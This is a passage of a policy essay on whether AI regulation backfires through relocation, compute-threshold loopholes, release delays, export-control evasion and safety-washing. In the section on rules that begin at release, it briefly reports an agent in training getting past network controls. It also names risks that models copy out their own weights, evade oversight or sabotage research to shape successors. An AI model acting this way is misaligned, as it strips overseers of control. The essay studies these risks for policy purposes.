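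The comparison with AI is imperfect, but Babiker's assumptions fit frontier AI better than most industries. A handful of companies watch each other closely, the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it, and many customers can switch models easily. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, points out that carbon prices have mostly been low and that governments have protected the industries most likely to leave, which helps explain why little carbon leakage has appeared so far. A high carbon price without that protection might have moved much more production abroad, and a costly AI rule might do the same to AI development.

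### When the United States restricted money for stem-cell research

Research may move more easily than factories. From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government did not fund work on new lines of human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into every type of cell in the body. Scientists could still use federal money for some existing lines, and they could study new ones with money from other sources.

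*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared papers citing important early stem cell studies with papers citing early studies of RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy didn't affect. American stem cell output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

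In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and compared their authors' locations with those of researchers working on RNA interference and other kinds of stem cell. They found no significant effect on total American output over the decade.

| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
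|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Both studies show an early dip, and the second suggests it mattered little in the long run. Much of the work moved within the United States. State governments provided $250 million in 2007 alone, and research became concentrated in the states that paid for it. California accounted for 30% of American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with flexible rules.

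Countries with tight rules did much worse. Their laws typically banned the research itself, which left scientists fewer ways around them than a limit on one source of funding would. We can't tell from these countries' small share how much of their research moved, because a country's share also falls when others do more research, and some of the work may never have happened.

The American policy may also have attracted new competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said American reluctance gave their countries an opening. A restriction could have a leakage rate above 1 if enough countries reacted like this. Governments that see AI as a source of national power might react more strongly than they did to stem cells.

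### How companies responded to Europe's AI rules

In an article on the politics of AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain that a company facing a new rule can comply, evade it or leave the market. They report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But withholding a model from a market doesn't move its training elsewhere.

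Europe's privacy rules, which are older than the AI Act, have also slowed the release of language models there, according to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026).

Europe is a poor test of whether rules drive AI developers away, because the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese and do little of their frontier training there. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, has had more to gain from changing the rules than from moving to escape them. Lancieri and colleagues think it partly succeeded in shaping regulation to suit its own interests.

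Companies can use the threat of leaving even if they never leave. Crum (2025) describes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* how pressure from the American government, European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The EU postponed part of it in the summer of 2026. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* that requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

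The same article gives an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. That could matter to a start-up with one product, but it is tiny compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A frontier developer would be unlikely to give up the European market to save that amount. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which may cost more.

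### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April. Three studies used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT, by comparing activity in Italy and nearby countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users and reported a 50% fall in output over the first two working days. That figure covers only the chance that a user linked to an organisation would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%. Other measures of output didn't change significantly, and the fall had disappeared by the third working day.

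Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using data on more than 36,000 people, they found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

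*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users over four months and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%. This is the best estimate of the whole ban's effect, since the other two studies cover only a few days on either side of its start. But all three measure the loss of only one tool, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

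Some Italians got around the ban. The 2023 study found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% over the week. People who searched for a workaround may not have used one, and Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds are unlikely to have changed their results much.

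According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), Italy's ban on ChatGPT ended when OpenAI complied with the authority's demands instead of leaving the country. The episode suggests that people may evade a rule on using AI even when the developer prefers to obey it. It provides little evidence about whether rules move development elsewhere, since OpenAI didn't train its models in Italy.

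### Have companies left American states?

American states are a better test, because a company can leave California without leaving the United States. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from large models, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York also passed a frontier AI law.

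OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California under SB 53. This counts against predictions that any frontier AI law would drive AI companies out of the state, but not against the warning about SB 1047, which would have required more. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did. Leaving California would also do little to avoid the law, because it covers companies based on their model size and revenue, not where their offices are.

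### Where companies build data centres

Some rules attract data-centre construction. Many countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process it locally. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) compares these laws with data-centre openings in 158 countries, 71 of which had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's.

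They found no response in most countries. But in economies whose industries sell mainly to consumers, about a third more data centres opened after the rules became that strict. Data centres for mining cryptocurrency, which the rules don't affect, showed no such increase, so a general building boom is an unlikely explanation. The effect was stronger where electricity was cheap.

These laws make foreign data centres more expensive to use, whereas a safety rule might do that to domestic ones, so the study gives no reason to expect safety rules to attract construction. It does suggest that companies will build in a country to keep access to its customers, if the country has suitable industries and power.

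A halt to construction would have the opposite effect. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new American data centres. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that if the United States alone stopped, computing power, capital and talent would "eventually regroup elsewhere" and restart the same progress, probably outside democratic control. An international treaty might prevent this, but a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI development.

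The bill restricts chip exports to keep construction from moving abroad. Leicht argues that supply chains would migrate over time and that developers could gather the chips already abroad. He also expects politicians to drop the harder parts of a pause as they rush to pass something before an election. If they kept the moratorium but dropped the export controls, companies could send American chips to new sites in Canada or Mexico.

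Leicht has good reason to expect a moratorium to move new construction, since companies can choose a different country for each site. But he doesn't estimate how much would move or how quickly. Companies could also keep training in their existing American data centres while they built new ones abroad. His argument depends on somebody less accountable taking over, and it isn't clear that a data centre in Canada would be more dangerous than the same company's data centre in Texas.

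### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. A company that has to change a product for a large market may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere. Other governments may also copy the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because the EU has often set standards for the rest of the world. Apple, for example, adopted USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

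Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant products abroad under five conditions:

- The market is too large to give up.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce good rules.
- Customers won't go elsewhere if the product gets slightly worse or more expensive.
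- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends on when the versions have to diverge. A company would have to build two models if the change came early in development, but it can add a warning label or switch off a feature for one country at the end. So a rule about how developers train a model is more likely to spread than a rule about what they put in an app. Meta and Apple could withhold AI from Europe partly because they didn't need a separate European version to sell in the rest of the world.

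Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect on high-risk systems, which they put at 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They named medical devices and some software for managing workers. This forecast still can't be tested because the EU has postponed the requirements.

They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, with China more likely to do so than the United States. Crum notes, however, that the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China signed, but its interest in regulatory cooperation seemed to fade after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments now treat AI as a matter of economic and military rivalry.

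Some European ideas have since appeared in American proposals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of what Amodei asked for in September was already EU law, though Amodei didn't mention this. The EU's law may have influenced the American proposals, or both may draw on the AI companies' own safety frameworks, which GovAI found had shaped parts of that law.

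If a rule spreads, the leakage rate can be negative. If a European rule removes one unit of danger at home and leads companies to remove another 0.1 units elsewhere, its total benefit is 10% larger than its benefit at home. A few of the carbon forecasts also showed negative leakage.

### How dangerous would the new location have to be?

Nobody has measured a leakage rate for frontier AI, so the table uses rates from the carbon studies to show how many times more dangerous displaced AI work would have to be for a rule to backfire. The calculation assumes the rule completely stops some activity at home.

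| Source of the rate | Leakage rate | Relative hazard needed |
|---|---|---|
| European climate policy if China joins (lost business only) | 3% | 33 |
| Average carbon forecast | 27% | 3.7 |
| Highest forecast in the review by Chen and colleagues | 90% | 1.1 |
| Babiker's highest forecast | 130% | 0.8 |

If work moves at the average rate, it would have to become almost four times as dangerous for a rule to backfire. A company that simply moves probably wouldn't become that much more dangerous, since it would take its staff and safety practices with it, though it might face weaker oversight or find it harder to protect its models from theft. A much larger increase in danger is more plausible if the company shuts down and a careless rival takes its customers. In Carlsmith's example of two countries in a race, the rival is only 1.2 times as dangerous (60% against 50%), so a rule would backfire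 only if more than 83% of the work moved.

Most AI laws don't stop anything, however. They make developers somewhat safer and may persuade a few to leave. Suppose a law lowers the danger from those who stay by a fraction s, while a fraction m of the activity moves and becomes h times as dangerous as it was. If the danger was 1 before the law, it is now:

**(1 − m)(1 − s) + mh**

The law backfires if this is more than 1, which happens when m is greater than s/(h − 1 + s).

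| Safety gain among those who stay | Share that must move if h = 1.2 | Share that must move if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 71% | 20% |
| 100% (a complete stop) | 83% | 33% |

If work that moves elsewhere is no more dangerous than before, a law of this kind can't backfire, however many developers leave. If it becomes three times as dangerous, a law that makes the remaining developers 2% safer backfires once about 1% of the activity moves. With a stronger law, much more of the activity would have to move before it backfired.

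But a weak law usually gives companies less reason to leave, as California's experience suggests. The laws most likely to backfire are expensive to obey, do little for safety and apply only to work done within one country's borders. A government can reduce the danger by regulating what companies sell in its market, wherever they build it, and by requiring them to spend their compliance budgets on precautions that work.

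## Do rules with gaps push development into less visible forms?

A developer can also escape a rule without relocating, by switching to something the rule doesn't cover. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The two superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground. The arms race continued and outsiders could see less of it, but far less fallout reached people, so the new tests did much less harm to public health than the old ones despite the very high leakage rate.

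A gap makes an AI rule backfire only if developers use it to do something more dangerous than they would have done with no rule. A developer whose model is below a legal threshold avoids certain duties, but without the rule no developer would have those duties.

### Where the compute thresholds lie

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the EU rule as it stood in July 2026. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold ten times higher.

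| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making private training data | The original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Models below the line | The European Commission can still classify one as a systemic risk | No duties |
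| Who has the most duties | Any provider of a model with systemic risk | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against basing thresholds on training compute alone, because better algorithms quickly make such thresholds outdated and compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

The European threshold now covers more than frontier models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. A low threshold covers many models that aren't especially dangerous, but raising it to spare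 smaller companies would also make it easier for large ones to build competitive models that stay below it.

### Getting more from less training

Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025) estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten. A developer could train a teacher above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold.

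European rules on counting compute leave room for this. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer must count the compute a teacher model uses to write private training data, including data that is thrown away, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, writing the data takes 2 × 10²⁴, and training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴. The student's official total is 8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, but it would be 5.8 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training were included. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the Commission's draft supported counting the teacher's training, so officials had considered the gap before they left it open.

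A developer can also let a model use more inference compute, which is the computing it does each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it reviewed imposes any duty based on inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one trained with 10²⁶.

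In exchange for that saving, the developer spends more on every answer. An answer that would normally cost a tenth of a cent would now cost between ten cents and a dollar. Few chatbot users would pay that much, but a company automating its own research might. An older model such as GPT-4 also might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute without substantial new research, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The paper suggests a second, lower threshold for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from long reasoning.

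Counting more carefully wouldn't fully close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. SB 53 counts both stages, but the total still falls about ninefold for an equally capable model.

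### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

The timing of the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 doesn't fit the idea that OpenAI was avoiding regulation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. An earlier American reporting rule, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, had ended in January when Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Epoch AI attributes the fall to competition and to the difficulty of using the new methods on larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another commercial reason, that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

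Companies in other fields respond to thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French companies cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many legal duties begin. The AI industry's clearest example is Nvidia's A800 chip. After the United States restricted exports of chips with fast connections in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 for China by cutting the connection speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which put it below the limit.

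A cluster of AI models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would be good evidence that developers are doing the same with training compute. The 33 models above the European line show that many developers don't try to stay below it. But that count includes only disclosed models, so it would miss any that someone had disguised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviewed has an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

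Models built to stay under a threshold wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous than the ones they replace. If a distilled model is as capable as a larger one, the main loss is that its developer doesn't have to test it or report on it, and without a threshold the developer wouldn't have to do so either. A smaller model is cheaper to run and easier to copy, so thieves or careless users could do more with it. But developers have strong commercial reasons to build small models anyway, so a threshold would add much risk only if it changed their plans substantially. The more serious worry is that the larger model used to train the distilled one may never be released outside the company.

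### Rules that begin at release

If a developer's duties begin when it releases a model, it can postpone them by delaying the release while its staff use the model, including to build the next one. Suppose a company usually releases each model a month after finishing it, and a new law requires three months of testing first. The public would then be four months behind the company instead of one. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap would grow from about one point to nearly five. If the law lets independent testers examine the model during those months, at least some people outside the company can see what it can do.

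The rule could also speed up the company's research. In Larsen and Dean's example for their cap, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers. If it moved all the chips serving customers to research while it waited, Greenblatt's formula suggests research would go about 12% faster. The real speedup would be smaller, because the company would still want to sell its older models.

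SB 53 partly covers this gap. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. But a large developer must also publish a plan for handling risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must send state officials a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

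The EU AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a company must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the exception doesn't let it train a commercial model unobserved. It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never means to sell, though lawyers think it may cover some of them.

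| Rule or policy | What it does about internal use | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Requires a published plan, regular risk summaries and protection for whistleblowers | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Requires early notice of large models and reports of serious incidents, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company | European Commission |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Delays the use of a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic |
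| OpenAI's monitoring | Makes staff pause a training run if they can't quickly rule out a problem | OpenAI |

None of these gives an outsider the power to stop a company from using its own model before release. Two options from Lifland and colleagues would go further. The temporary pause would cover internal models, and the nine-month wait would delay companies' use of a new model for AI research. One reason for the wait is to put off the point at which an AI system could sabotage research and shape its successor to share its own goals.

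It is hard to tell how much release rules have widened the gap so far, because companies also hold models back by choice. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability.

Keeping a model inside a company prevents criminals from misusing it, as long as they can't get access. But it increases other dangers, because an internal model may work close to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models, and few outsiders can check on it. The OpenAI agent that got past network controls in September 2026 was still in training, so a rule on releasing models would not have prevented that incident. A release rule is therefore more likely to backfire if the main danger is losing control of AI than if it is misuse.

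### Exemptions for national security

Governments usually exempt their own security work from AI rules. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 has a narrower exception, which excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Bostrom warns that a pause with such an exemption could push AI work from civilian to military projects. He thinks this might lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and democratic control, and perhaps less competent alignment work. It might also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.

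Today's exemptions give companies little reason to move their work into exempt areas. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still follow the rules for the public version, and those duties are light compared with the value of the civilian market. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract's maximum is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

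The military exemption would matter much more in a full pause. If military projects were the only legal way to build stronger models, companies with idle chips and researchers would want to join them, and governments might take over the cost. The shift to military work could be large even if nobody planned it. Unlike most gaps in AI rules, this one becomes more attractive as the rules for civilians get stricter.

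Military work would have at least one advantage over work at AI companies. Armed forces have long experience of guarding secrets, while *We're Not Ready* named weak information security as one way AI companies were unprepared. But a secret project gives rival countries reason to suspect the worst, and outside scientists can't point out its mistakes. A government could reduce the danger by exempting the military use of existing models from its rules, but not the training of more capable ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar limit on their own armed forces in 1963, when they agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test.

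### The green paradox

A restriction announced in advance leaves another gap before it starts. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn used the term "green paradox" for the possibility that climate policy makes companies burn more fossil fuel in the meantime. Suppose an oil producer can sell a barrel for $50 now or for $52.50 next year. If it can earn 5% interest, the two are worth the same. The government then announces a tax of $10 a barrel from next year. If the producer can't pass the tax on to buyers, a barrel sold next year brings in only $42.50, which is worth about $40 today, so the producer pumps more oil now.

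Economists have found signs of this, but the effects have mostly been small:

- The United States passed a law against acid rain in 1990, and its limits on power stations began in 1995. In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) found that coal prices fell in between. Coal use may have risen a little, but they found no increase in the use of the dirtiest coal.
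- In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) studied coal markets when an American climate bill collapsed in 2010. He estimated that the prospect of the bill had added more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of a year's American emissions.
- Landowners reacted more strongly to rules on endangered species. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, found that forest owners in North Carolina cut trees earlier when they were close to colonies of a protected woodpecker, whose arrival would have restricted logging.

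The landowners could act quickly and alone, and the birds' habitat took decades to grow back. Power stations were bound by long-term contracts and other rules, so they had less freedom to burn more coal. An AI developer that expects a pause is somewhere in between. It would like to finish a large training run first, but it can't without more chips and electricity than it has.

The EU AI Act provides a small test of whether developers rush to beat a deadline. Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line, while later models had to comply from the start. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, missing the extra two years by five days. One release is limited evidence, but it suggests that the deadline had little effect on OpenAI's schedule, though a ban on training would give developers a much stronger reason to hurry.

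### Buying chips before the door closes

Chip export controls have come closer to the green paradox. The United States has tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China several times since 2022, and buyers have learned to expect more. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly from fear of new controls, which came two months later. In early 2025 The Information reported orders of at least $16 billion for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The US government began requiring licences for it that April. Fear of controls was only one reason for the H20 orders, since the success of DeepSeek's models had also increased demand.

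Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year, and its supplier announces a ban that will start in six months. If the country gets 150,000 chips in that time instead of its usual 50,000, it will have stockpiled a year's supply.

| Time since the announcement | Chips bought without a ban | Chips bought with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 18 months | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 years | 300,000 | 150,000 |

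For the first 18 months, the ban leaves the country with more chips than it would otherwise have had, and after that with fewer. If dangerous AI is less than 18 months away, the announcement has backfired. The stockpile also becomes outdated, since at the recent rate of improvement the same money buys about 2.2 times as much performance after two years. A government can prevent most stockpiling by making a rule effective immediately, as the United States did with the H20, but a law that takes a year to pass gives buyers a year to stockpile.

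### Renting, copying and making chips at home

Besides stockpiling chips and the smuggling that Epoch AI has tried to measure, Chinese companies can get round the controls by renting computing power in another country. Export rules cover the sale of a chip more clearly than its remote use. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who each flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data to use rented servers there. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

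Rented chips may be less worrying than smuggled or Chinese-made ones. The owner of a data centre can find out who its customers are, keep records and cut them off, while nobody outside China can do that with the other two kinds. If a government restricts renting but leaves the other routes open, some of the work could become harder to see. But renting is safer only if somebody does check, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that an earlier American reporting rule assumed cloud companies could recognise and report the training runs that mattered.

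Distillation makes up for a shortage of chips because the student model benefits from computing that someone else has paid for. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

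The importance of distillation is disputed. Reuters reported in November that, according to one American official, Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both accounts could be right about different companies. The accusations show that copying is widespread, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar models trained without those exchanges.

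Distillation may be more useful for keeping up with leading developers than for overtaking them, because the student model depends on a better teacher model. It could still add to the danger if the student learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards and the developer then publishes the weights for anyone to change.

Chinese companies are also making more of their own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each were as good as an Nvidia H100, that would be less than a third of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026.

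### Do leaky controls help the rival in the end?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, partial controls are worse than either extreme because they give China a reason to build its own industry and enough chips to get by in the meantime. Free trade would keep China dependent on American chips, and a complete blockade would at least deprive it of them. Huang may be right, but he has an interest in selling more chips.

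Supporters of the controls reply that China still has far too few chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026, because Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

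Both readings can be true at different times. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10 more, and its own output would grow by 30% a year. Leaky controls cut imports to 30 but make domestic output double every year. China's yearly supply is then lower than it would have been without controls for the first four years and higher from the fifth, and its total stock is higher from the sixth. Anyone who expects superintelligence within five years should favour the leaky controls, while someone who expects it in fifteen has reason to worry about them.

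The example favors critics of the controls because it attributes all the extra growth to the controls. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. If China would have built its own chip industry almost as fast without the controls, closing the leaks does the United States little harm, and reopening trade wouldn't restore China's old dependence on American chips.

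## Does token safety work crowd out the real thing?

Even a safety measure that nobody evades can do harm if people believe it achieves more than it does. In the first section's example, a half-measure on its own lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, but expected risk rose because the half-measure satisfied people who would otherwise have pushed for the full step. Critics raise this objection to company pledges, safety research and published safety policies. They use the term "safety-washing" for presenting work or commitments as safety when they add little, which makes the developer appear more careful than it is.

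### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, after seeing hotels ask guests to help the planet by reusing their towels. This saved some water, but it also cut the hotels' laundry bills, and Westerveld saw little other sign that they cared about the environment.

By 2019 critics of the technology industry were talking about ethics-washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He complained that the group had watered down its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, into "critical concerns". He thought companies were encouraging debates about ethics to delay binding laws. Adam Scholl's 2022 essay "Safetywashing" applied the same idea to AI safety.

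The accusation can refer to three different harms:

- Money and researchers meant for safety go to work that mainly makes AI more capable.
- A pledge or policy leads people to trust a developer more than they should.
- A weak measure reduces the support, money or effort available for a stronger one, which is called crowding out.

Token safety work can crowd out stronger measures without anyone lying. A company that hires outside testers only to improve its image still gets its models tested. Sincere work that falls short may do more to crowd out a law than a cynical pledge would, because it is more convincing. Insincerity is a good reason to distrust a company's next promise, but the harm depends on what the work achieves and what people would have done without it.

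### Safety tests that measure capability

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a developer can score higher on it by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how many safety benchmarks have this weakness.

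The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 general capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

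| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
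| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to break its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The safety benchmarks included QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers had used to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, though neither looks like an obvious safety test.

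Small differences in how a benchmark is scored can change what it measures. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. In a simplified version with one stated probability per answer, a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.10 scored by an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

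A high correlation shows that safety-washing would be easy, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it. The researchers give one example, in which Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. The researchers suggest that mislabelling happens because people assume anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and scientists present their work as safety to win grants.

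The correlations compare different models, so they don't measure what a particular safety technique does to one model. A technique could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though both qualities usually rise together. Ren and colleagues answer that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible advice if developers can wait for the larger model, but less so if the current one is already causing harm.

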